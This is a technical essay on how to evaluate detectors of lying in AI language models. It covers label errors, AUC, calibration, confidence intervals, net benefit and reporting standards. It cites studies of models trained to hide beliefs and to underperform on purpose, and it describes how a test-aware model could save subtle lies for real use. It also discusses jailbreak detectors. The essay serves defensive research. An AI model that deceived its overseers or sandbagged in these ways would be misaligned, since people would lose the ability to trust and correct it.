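Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies automatically. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each test, and about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model judges a message differently if it appears to be its own, 46% changed.

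These figures show how often two labelling methods disagreed, and the second method also makes mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 transcripts (82%) across seven categories. They agreed on all 10 sycophancy transcripts but only 6 of the 10 games transcripts. This check didn't include self-sycophancy, where the labels had changed most. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

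Cooney and colleagues found a more basic problem in Liars' Bench, where many of the Harm Pressure questions seem to have faulty answer keys. The questions are multiple-choice and cover dangerous knowledge, and a model counts as lying if it answers correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the user states a harmful purpose. The researchers checked the questions with a model trained not to refuse requests, which flagged 20% as having a wrong listed answer, 8% as having several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. That model may have made mistakes, but spot checks by hand found a similarly high error rate in the questions.

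When they then checked the transcripts from Llama-3.3-70B, the checking model disagreed with the label on 13% of those marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. The difference may arise because a model is more likely to change its answer to a faulty question, even when it isn't lying. But Harm Pressure questions can be more reliable than this. In a version that other researchers generated separately, the check flagged only one label as wrong, and Cooney and colleagues thought that label was correct. It also flagged 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

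### Verifying beliefs in the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can be evidence of what they believe. Cooney and colleagues relied mainly on this evidence for the models they had trained to hide something, and removed any transcript whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. A model that reasons "I do know the user is female" and then denies knowing it is a much clearer case of deception than a model that only denies it.

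The written reasoning might not reflect what the model is computing, particularly since the models were trained on it. Cooney and colleagues therefore also tested whether the belief affected behaviour on new tasks. The models that assume the user's gender acted on that assumption in 60% of new cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The models trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. Some failures on the gender tasks are unsurprising, because a model could often answer properly without using its belief.

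This method favours detectors that read the reasoning. Suppose that a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals only 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 57 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40. Its TPR is 61% on all 100 lies, but 95% if researchers keep only the 60 they can verify. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their judge's results. They add that the problem is more general, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets tend to contain only lies that some method can already detect.

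### Random label errors lower AUC

Suppose that 10% of the transcripts labelled as lies are really honest, and 10% of those labelled honest are really lies. If the errors are random, we can work out the AUC of a perfect detector by picking one transcript from each labelled class:

- In 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, both labels are right, and the detector ranks the pair correctly.
- In 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, both labels are wrong, so its correct ranking counts as a mistake.
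- In the other 18%, both transcripts are lies or both are honest, so it ranks them in the labelled order half of the time.

Its AUC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. More generally, if a is the share of labelled lies that are really honest and c is the share of transcripts labelled honest that are really lies:

measured AUC = (1 − a − c) × true AUC + (a + c)/2

This follows from a result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019). The same formula holds for balanced accuracy. In both cases, the labelling errors must be random within each class, meaning that mislabelled lies have the same distribution of scores as other lies, and likewise for honest transcripts.

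Random label errors shrink the gap between two detectors' AUCs but don't change which is higher. With 10% errors in each class, true AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.78 and 0.74, while an AUC of 0.5 stays at 0.5. If the disagreements that Cooney and colleagues found were all random label errors (a = 0.34, c = 0.13), even a perfect detector would score only 0.765. At those error rates, the AUC of 0.49 that Goyal and colleagues measured for their Llama-3.3-70B probe on the harmful multiple-choice questions would correspond to a true AUC of 0.48, so random errors can't explain why the probe failed.

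The formula also provides a check on the labels, because no detector's AUC should exceed 1 − (a + c)/2 except by chance. If GPT-5's labels were wrong as often as it disagreed with the human annotator, about 18% in each class, this ceiling would be 0.82. Yet Hopkins and colleagues report AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B when simply prompted to detect lies. Either the labels are much better than that small comparison suggests, or Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 tend to make the same mistakes.

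When lies are rare, even a careful labeller's errors are serious. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are lies, and the labeller mislabels 1% of the lies and 1% of the honest transcripts. The labeller then marks 99 real lies and 99 honest transcripts as lies, so half of the labelled lies are honest, and a perfect detector's AUC against these labels would be about 0.75. The formula requires the share of each labelled class that is wrong, which *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) also calls the noise rate. That share is 50% for the labelled lies, although the labeller is right 99% of the time.

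Measured false positive rates are also sensitive to label errors. For the detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, if 1% of the transcripts labelled honest are really lies, the measured FPR is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 95%, or about 1.9%. If 10% are, it is 10.4%. Rereading the apparent false alarms would reveal many of these errors. But correcting only the labels that differ from the detector's output would make it look too good, because wrong labels that match its output would stay. A fair check also includes a random sample of the other transcripts.

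### Correct probabilities can look wrong

Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated, but the labeller gets 10% of lies and 10% of honest transcripts wrong at random. Among transcripts with a probability of p, the share labelled as lies is 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p):

| Stated probability | True share of lies | Share labelled as lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
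| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the curve on the reliability diagram is too flat, so the detector looks overconfident even when all its probabilities are right. A perfect detector, which gives every lie a 1 and every honest transcript a 0, would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.1 instead of 0, and its log loss would be infinite.

Recalibrating on these labels would change a correct 0.9 to 0.82. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also warns that recalibrating towards annotators' agreement can make the true calibration worse. When lies are rare, the relative error can be much larger. If 0.1% of the transcripts in a group are lies and the labeller wrongly marks 1% of honest transcripts as lies, about 1.1% of the group will be labelled as lies.

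If the error rate is known, it is possible to correct the diagram without finding out which labels are wrong. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) does this group by group. With two classes and an error rate of ε in both, the correction is:

true share = (labelled share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With an error rate of ε = 0.1, a labelled share of 0.82 becomes a true share of 0.90. A wrong value of ε can give impossible results. In the earlier example with 1,000 transcripts, 2% of the lowest-scoring group were labelled as lies. Assuming an error rate of 5% would give a true share of −3%, so the rate of random errors in that group is probably below 5%.

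### Systematic label errors can favour the wrong detector

Label errors are systematic when they depend on something a detector can pick up. Hopkins and colleagues found an example in their first labels for sycophancy. Adding a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, either towards the user's view or away from it. Their automatic rule counted every random change towards the user's view as a lie.

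Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labelled as lies and 100 labelled honest, and the model agrees with the user in all of the first group and none of the second. Thirty of the labelled lies are random changes rather than real lies. A detector that only checks whether the model agrees with the user has an AUC of 1 on these labels. A detector that recognises real lies perfectly gives the 30 random changes the same score as the honest transcripts, so its AUC is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. With correct labels, the perfect detector would score 1 and the agreement detector 0.88.

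Labelling errors can be systematic without reversing the order of detectors. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which maximising AUC on the wrong labels still leads to the ranking that is best on the true labels, even if the errors vary from case to case. These conditions concern how the errors relate to the true probability of deception, so they are hard to check on transcripts without a set of trustworthy labels.

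More data doesn't remove either kind of label error. With 10% random errors in each class, a perfect detector's measured AUC approaches 0.90 as the test set grows, and the confidence interval narrows around 0.90 instead of the true value of 1.0.

### Intervals for false positive rates

A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a result. Suppose a detector raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 honest transcripts. A common formula for the 95% interval of a share p measured on n transcripts, the Wilson interval, is:

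[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For p = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a base rate of 0.1% and a TPR of 95%, precision (the share of flags that are correct) is about 15% if the FPR is 0.5% and about 5% if it is 1.8%.

If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 honest transcripts, an FPR of nearly 1% is still plausible. With a true FPR of f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when f is about 1%. For n honest transcripts, this upper limit is roughly 3/n. Cooney and colleagues had 50 honest control questions for their mathematics models, so even with no false alarms, an FPR of almost 6% would have been plausible.

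Small samples also make TPRs and checks on labels imprecise. The AgentDecept probe's reported percentage suggests that it caught 7 of 37 deceptive records at an FPR of 1%. If so, the interval for its TPR is 9% to 34%. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotator on all 10 sycophancy examples, but the true agreement rate could be as low as 72%.

### Intervals for AUC

One standard method for AUC, known as DeLong's method, looks at how much individual transcripts differ. For each lie, calculate the share of honest transcripts that it outscores. For each honest transcript, calculate the share of lies that outscore it. In the ten-transcript example, these shares are:

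- lies A, B, D and F: 1, 1, 5/6 and 4/6
- honest transcripts C, E, G, H, I and J: 2/4, 3/4, 1, 1, 1 and 1

Both lists have a mean of 0.875, the AUC. With L lies and H honest transcripts:

standard error = √(variance of the lies' shares / L + variance of the honest transcripts' shares / H)

Here the variances are 0.0255 and 0.0438, which gives a standard error of 0.117. The 95% interval is 0.875 ± 1.96 × 0.117, or 0.65 to 1.10. AUC can't exceed 1, so the method is unreliable with ten transcripts. If 40 lies and 60 honest transcripts had the same pattern of scores, the interval would be 0.81 to 0.94. With 400 lies and 600 honest transcripts, it would be 0.85 to 0.90.

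The bootstrap is an alternative that works for almost any measure. You draw transcripts at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. You then calculate AUC on that sample, repeat both steps a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two detectors, you calculate the difference between their AUCs in each sample, since both have judged the same transcripts.

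Neither method works if every lie outscores every honest transcript. All the shares are then 1 and every bootstrap sample has an AUC of 1, so both intervals have zero width, even if the test has only ten transcripts.

### How many transcripts does a reliability diagram need?

A reliability diagram needs more transcripts than AUC does, because each group needs enough to estimate its own share of lies. If about half of a group are lies, the 95% interval for that share is roughly ±10 percentage points with 100 transcripts and ±5 points with 400. Five equal-sized groups would therefore need about 500 transcripts in total for ±10 points and 2,000 for ±5 points.

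Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 1% of transcripts are lies, a random sample would need about 20,000 transcripts to contain 200 lies. Adding extra lies to the sample reduces the number of transcripts needed, but it changes the base rate, so the probabilities then need correcting.

Checking low probabilities takes especially large groups of transcripts. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts with a stated probability of 1% are lies, the interval for the true share is 0.5% to 1.8%.

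### Transcripts that share a question or scenario

These intervals assume that transcripts are independent. Many test sets break this assumption. For example, the test set of Goyal and colleagues has 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. If a detector wrongly flags one honest reply about a statement, it will probably flag others about the same statement.

If the 1,000 honest transcripts come from 100 scenarios with ten transcripts each, and all 10 false alarms come from one scenario, the detector has failed on 1 scenario in 100. Applying the Wilson formula to scenarios gives an interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, much wider than the 0.5% to 1.8% from treating the transcripts as independent.

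Usually the results within a scenario are only partly alike. If ρ is the correlation between two transcripts from the same scenario and m is the number of transcripts per scenario, then:

effective number of transcripts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and m = 10, 1,000 transcripts give about as much information as 182 independent ones.

The cluster bootstrap allows for this without an estimate of ρ. It draws whole scenarios instead of single transcripts:

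1. Put all the transcripts from each scenario in one group, including both lies and honest replies.
2. Draw as many groups as there are in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw.
3. Calculate AUC, FPR or any other measure on all the transcripts in the drawn groups, counting a group twice if it was drawn twice.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

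In the example, an ordinary bootstrap gives an FPR interval of 0.4% to 1.7%. The cluster bootstrap gives 0% to 3%, because the one bad scenario is missing from some samples and appears three times in others. Even this interval is too narrow, since counting scenarios gives an upper limit of 5.4%. The cluster bootstrap needs many groups, including more than one or two that contain errors.

The choice of group matters when transcripts can share either a question or a prompt, as in the trivia set of Cooney and colleagues. Each question in that set has two replies, while each of the 128 prompts has about 39. Grouping by question would not account for the similarity between replies to the same prompt, so the interval could still be too narrow. Grouping by prompt would probably matter more, because each prompt affects many more replies.

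For claims about new kinds of lie, examples should be grouped by kind of lie. Hopkins and colleagues' roughly 200,000 examples come from only 12 settings, and Cooney and colleagues' 13 trained models have only seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Thousands more transcripts from the same settings would make the results for those settings more precise, but would show little about how a detector would perform on an untested kind of lie.

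## How should accuracy, AUC and calibration be reported together?

The figures that matter most depend on how people will use the detector. An auditor who reads the most suspicious transcripts needs a good ranking near the top. A developer whose system automatically blocks flagged replies needs the TPR and FPR at the threshold in use. A safety argument that includes a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model does not believe X" needs trustworthy probabilities.

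### Matching the measure to the use

Suppose an auditor has time to read 140 of the 1,000 transcripts from the calibration example. The 140 with the highest scores contain 105 lies, or 48% of the total, while 140 picked at random would contain about 31. These counts are more useful to the auditor than the AUC of 0.875, which also depends on the order of the 860 transcripts that nobody will read. This auditor doesn't need the scores to be accurate probabilities.

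When a detector flags transcripts automatically, nobody checks each verdict before it takes effect. The evaluation therefore has to use the deployed system's threshold and transcripts like those the system will process.

Claims about what a model believes are the most demanding use. They usually depend on transcripts that the detector did not flag, for example when a model denies having a hidden goal and the detector passes the denial. The chance that such a denial is still a lie is:

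P(lie | passed) = b × (1 − TPR) / [b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b) × (1 − FPR)]

Here b is the chance of a lie before the test. Suppose auditors start at 20%, and the detector has a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 1%. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.65, equal to the Did-You-Lie probe's median on trained lies. If the detector passes a denial, the chance of a lie falls only from 20% to 15%. Lowering it to 5% at the same FPR would take a TPR of about 79%, or about 95% if the auditors had started at 50%. If they had started at 4%, they could have claimed 95% confidence that the denial was honest without running the detector. Auditors who make such a claim should therefore report the starting probability and their reasons for it.

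Asking the model 40 similar questions doesn't provide 40 independent tests either, because the denials are likely to resemble each other.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, which need different amounts of evidence. Under the weak hope, auditors combine a detector's output with evidence from other tools, so the detector can be useful with only moderate accuracy, even if it picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying. Under the strong hope, a detector supports high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

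One argument for concentrating on the weak hope is that auditors ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly. The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may need to know their own goals to pursue them consistently without being caught. A single harmful action might be a mistake that won't recur, but a repeat is more likely if the model also held a harmful goal.

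Cooney and colleagues focus on the strong hope and conclude that current methods are far from achieving it, while the weak hope remains plausible. Their results on trained lies fit this view. A detector with an AUC of 0.75 can help an auditor decide what to read first, but that score does not justify 95% confidence in any conclusion.

A calibrated detector wouldn't be enough for the strong hope either. Cooney and colleagues sketch an argument that starts from the share of lies a detector misses in tests, then has to show that the share will be similar in real use. A capable model that recognised the test might tell easily detected lies there and save subtler ones for later, which would make the measured TPR higher than the TPR in real use.

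### Four views on what to report

Hopkins and colleagues report only AUC, which suits research into whether a method works at all on new kinds of lie but isn't enough for someone choosing a detector to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because AUC doesn't account for the consequences of errors. The paper still defends AUC against the criticism that it misleads when positives are rare, since AUC was only meant to measure ranking.

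Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a preset threshold, alongside AUC and TPR. Balanced accuracy falls when the threshold is badly placed, but it doesn't show whether the errors are missed lies or false alarms.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a strict FPR, such as 1%, along with the detector's actual FPR on realistic traffic. They treat AUC as a secondary measure, and their jailbreak results strongly support this. Some detectors had a mean AUC of up to 0.96 across twelve kinds of jailbreak, but at an intended FPR of 1%, none of the detectors that use a model's internals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average.

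The TPR at a single FPR can also mislead, because a small change in the FPR can change the TPR a lot. For one detector and one kind of jailbreak, the TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. It is therefore safer to report the TPR at several FPRs.

A 1% limit on the FPR is also arbitrary. Suppose a detector catches half of all lies at that FPR. If 10% of 10,000 transcripts are lies, it catches 500 lies and raises 90 false alarms, and the auditor could probably accept more false alarms by lowering the threshold. If 0.1% are lies, it catches five and raises about 100 false alarms, which may already be too many. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed targets for similar reasons. A requirement to find at least 90% of cancers, for example, can imply very different trade-offs between errors depending on how common cancer is and how well the model works.

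The fourth view comes from clinical prediction, where models estimate a patient's risk of disease. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures and consider four items essential:

- AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of usefulness for decisions, such as net benefit
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, shown separately for patients with and without the disease

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), a review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, warns against relying on accuracy or balanced accuracy. In one of its examples, a model for ovarian cancer was tested on 894 women, with a risk of 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. The model understated risk, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Recalibration improved its Brier score and log loss but lowered its accuracy at the 10% threshold. The recalibrated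 probabilities were higher and put more women above the threshold, so the model caught more cancers but also flagged more benign tumours. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary surgery as equal errors, while a 10% threshold implies that the missed cancer is nine times as bad.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is less prescriptive. Its 27-item checklist sets minimum standards for reporting clinical prediction models, but not for how to evaluate them. Under the checklist, authors should list every performance measure they used, such as measures of discrimination (ranking), calibration or clinical usefulness, and explain why they used it. They should also explain how they chose any thresholds, describe differences between the training and test data, give confidence intervals, and report the results of any recalibration.

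The clinical approach seems the best starting point for deception detectors that people will rely on, because it covers both the ranking and the probabilities. But TPR, FPR and accuracy at the chosen threshold deserve more prominence than Van Calster and colleagues give them, which is only as an addition to their four items. Their choice makes sense when a doctor sees a probability and weighs it, but many deception detectors give only a score and a verdict, and people act on the verdict.

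### Net benefit

Net benefit puts lies caught and false alarms on one scale. It starts from a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a missed lie is m times as bad as a false alarm, the matching threshold is t = 1/(m + 1), and with N transcripts:

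net benefit = lies caught / N − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

Suppose an auditor considers a missed lie four times as bad as reading an honest transcript for nothing. The threshold is then 0.2, and each false alarm cancels a quarter of a caught lie. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, four of the five groups have a mean probability above 0.2. They contain 210 lies and 390 honest transcripts:

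net benefit = 0.210 − 0.390 × 0.25 = 0.1125

This is as good as finding about 112 lies per 1,000 transcripts with no false alarms. The detector's probabilities are too high, though, and subtracting 1.19 from their log-odds corrects most of the error. The group at 0.3 then moves to about 0.12, below the threshold:

| Rule | Flagged | Lies caught | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
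| Original probability above 0.2 | 600 | 210 | 390 | 0.1125 |
| Recalibrated probability above 0.2 | 400 | 190 | 210 | 0.1375 |
| Flag everything | 1,000 | 218 | 782 | 0.0225 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration raises net benefit even though the AUC stays the same. With the original probabilities, the auditor reads 200 more transcripts than with the recalibrated ones and finds 20 more lies. That is nine false alarms for each extra lie, and the auditor would accept at most four.

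If a missed lie and a false alarm are equally bad, t is 0.5 and net benefit equals the detector's accuracy minus the accuracy of never flagging, so comparing accuracy with that baseline is a simple version of the same test. For scores that aren't probabilities, an evaluator can count the lies caught and the false alarms at whatever threshold is in use, and multiply the number of false alarms by 1/m.

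The value of m is debatable, so researchers often plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "preference" and "benefit" to make the plot easier to read. For the ovarian cancer model, discussions with doctors from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor accepts 19 unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. An audit team would need to agree on its own range.

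Net benefit also depends on the base rate. If only 1% of transcripts were lies and the TPR and FPR stayed the same, the recalibrated rule in the table would have a net benefit of −0.06, so the auditor would do better to flag nothing. Correcting the probabilities for the new base rate would fix this, leaving fewer transcripts above 0.2.

### What researchers asked for at a workshop

In February 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, brought about 25 researchers together in San Francisco to discuss deception in AI. As FAR.AI staff report in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), the participants voted on 15 principles for evaluating detection methods. Five emerged as essential:

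- explain how you know whether the model is lying
- state the assumptions on which the method depends
- test whether it works outside its training distribution
- define exactly what it is meant to detect
- describe the kinds of input used to test it

None of these five principles is about a particular performance measure. The closest principle was to document the intended balance between false positives and false negatives. Seven participants considered it essential, five thought it would be nice to have, and two chose neither. One participant suggested requiring it for detectors in use but not for research papers. The participants also agreed that a developer making safety claims about a released model should meet a higher standard than a paper exploring a new technique.

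This order of priorities makes sense because an AUC means little if nobody knows how the researchers identified the lies. But a detector could satisfy all five principles and still have a badly placed threshold or inaccurate probabilities, so anyone planning to use it also needs the performance figures.

### A reporting procedure

The steps below combine these recommendations for a detector that has already been trained.

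1. **Freeze the detector and its threshold before looking at the test labels.** State which transcripts you used to set the threshold and what FPR you were aiming for. If training involves randomness, report the spread over several runs. Tehabsim and colleagues reran one published jailbreak detector with about 50 random seeds for each of four subject models. The seed in the released version ranked first by mean AUC on three of them and second on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why, but a reader who saw only the released version would expect too much.

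2. **State the base rate and how you labelled the lies.** Give the number of lies and honest transcripts, and say whether the mix reflects real use or you chose it. Describe the kinds of lie. The workshop participants thought that simple instructed lies were too easy or unrealistic to be informative.

3. **Report AUC for each test set and each subject model.** A pooled figure can hide a failure on one kind of lie, or look too low because subject models have different score levels. Compare detectors only on the same transcripts.

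4. **Report TPR, FPR and accuracy at the frozen threshold.** Put the accuracy of never flagging next to the detector's own. If the threshold turns out to be a poor one, report that result first and any result with a new threshold separately.

5. **Show the reliability diagram with the number of transcripts in each group.** Add the calibration intercept and slope, which show the direction of the error, and the Brier score next to that of always giving the base rate. If the scores aren't meant as probabilities, say so and skip this step until you have recalibrated them.

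6. **Report recalibrated results separately.** Say how many labelled transcripts you used, where they came from and which method you fitted. Keep them out of the test set. A good result after recalibration shows what the detector can do with those labels, and a user without similar labels shouldn't expect it.

7. **Give precision at several assumed base rates.** The share of lies in real use is rarely known, so a range is more honest than one figure.

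For a detector that supports decisions, net benefit is worth adding, over a range of assumptions about how harmful each type of error is. Every test-set performance estimate should have a confidence interval that accounts for transcripts sharing a question or scenario.

### A specimen report

Suppose all 1,000 transcripts come from one subject model, and the evaluators fixed a threshold of 0.5 before the test. We again give every transcript its group's mean score, so the 160 transcripts in the middle group score exactly 0.5. The detector flags only scores above the threshold, so it does not flag any of them.

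| Item | Result, with 95% interval where given |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 transcripts, 218 lies (base rate 21.8%) |
| AUC | 0.875 (0.85 to 0.90) |
| Flagged at 0.5 | 240 transcripts, 150 of them lies |
| TPR | 68.8% (62% to 75%) |
| FPR | 11.5% (9.5% to 13.9%) |
| Accuracy | 84.2%; never flagging: 78.2% |
| Lies out of transcripts, by mean prediction | 0.1: 8 of 400; 0.3: 20 of 200; 0.5: 40 of 160; 0.7: 45 of 100; 0.9: 105 of 140 |
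| Mean prediction | 0.376; observed share of lies: 0.218 |
| Calibration intercept | −1.19 (−1.37 to −1.00) |
| Calibration slope | 1.11 (0.97 to 1.26) |
| Brier score | 0.137; always giving the base rate: 0.170 |
| Precision in the test set | 62.5% |
| Precision at a base rate of 10% | 39.9% |
| Precision at a base rate of 1% | 5.7% |
| Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 0.6% |

The intervals assume independent transcripts. The precision figures for other base rates also assume that the TPR and FPR stay the same.

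At a threshold of 0.5, the detector is 6 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that never flags a transcript. If only 1% of transcripts were deceptive, about one in 18 flags would be correct.

How the detector treats the middle group makes a large difference. If it also flagged scores of 0.5, TPR would rise to 87.2% and FPR to 26.9%. Accuracy would fall to 76.2%, below the 78.2% from never flagging. Exact ties at the threshold are rare for probes but common for judge models that give whole-number grades.

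The recalibrated results go in a separate table. Suppose the evaluators label another 300 transcripts from the same source and find the same shift of −1.19 in log-odds:

| Item | Original | Recalibrated with 300 labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Mean prediction | 0.376 | 0.218 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.158 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Flagged above 0.5 | 240 | 140 |
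| TPR | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| FPR | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 85.2% |

The TPR falls because a threshold of 0.5 is stricter on the new scale. To keep the original verdicts, the evaluators would have to move the threshold to 0.23. The recalibrated figures are also slightly optimistic, since a real sample of 300 wouldn't give exactly the same shift. The shift's 95% interval would be about ±0.34 in log-odds, so an original score of 0.5 could become anything from about 0.18 to 0.30.

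### When the measures disagree

Two detectors can miss the same lies for different reasons, and comparing the measures helps to tell the reasons apart. Tehabsim and colleagues describe two jailbreak detectors for Llama-3 that both caught almost none of one kind of jailbreak at an intended FPR of 5%. One had an AUC of 0.59 on these jailbreaks, so it barely separated them from harmless prompts. The other had an AUC of 0.92, but almost all its scores for the jailbreaks fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold might help the second detector catch more of them, though with more false alarms, while the first needs better scores.

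The table lists common disagreements of this kind for deception detectors. The causes are likely ones rather than certain ones.

| Result | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High AUC, but accuracy below that of never flagging | The threshold is too low, or lies are rare | Look at TPR and FPR separately; compare the FPR with its intended value |
| High AUC, but low TPR at an FPR of 1% | A few honest transcripts outscore most lies | Read those transcripts, check their labels, and plot TPR for FPRs up to 10% |
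| High accuracy, but AUC near 0.5 | Nearly all transcripts belong to one class | Compare accuracy with that of always choosing the larger class |
| Good calibration, but low AUC | Most probabilities are close to the base rate | Look at the spread of scores; try a different detector or new training data |
| High AUC, slope near 1, but intercept far from 0 | The base rate has changed, or all scores have shifted | Correct for the new base rate, then check the result on labelled transcripts |
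| High AUC, but slope well below 1 | The detector is overconfident, or random label errors flatten the curve | Relabel a random sample before recalibrating |
| High AUC for each subject model, but lower when pooled | Subject models have different score levels | Draw a reliability diagram for each subject model |
| High AUC on familiar lies, but low on new ones | The detector relies on a cue such as an instruction to lie | Test lies and honest replies under the same prompt |
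| AUC well below 0.5 | The labels are swapped, or a cue points the other way | Check the labels, then test a reversed score on fresh transcripts |

More than one cause can apply at once. On a new kind of lie, a detector may rank transcripts less well and have a misplaced threshold, and the base rate may also have changed. It is best to check the labels first, since all the other tests depend on them, and then the ranking within each subject model and kind of lie. If that ranking is poor, the detector itself needs changing. If it is good, a few hundred labelled transcripts from the new setting may be enough to correct the threshold and account for the new base rate.
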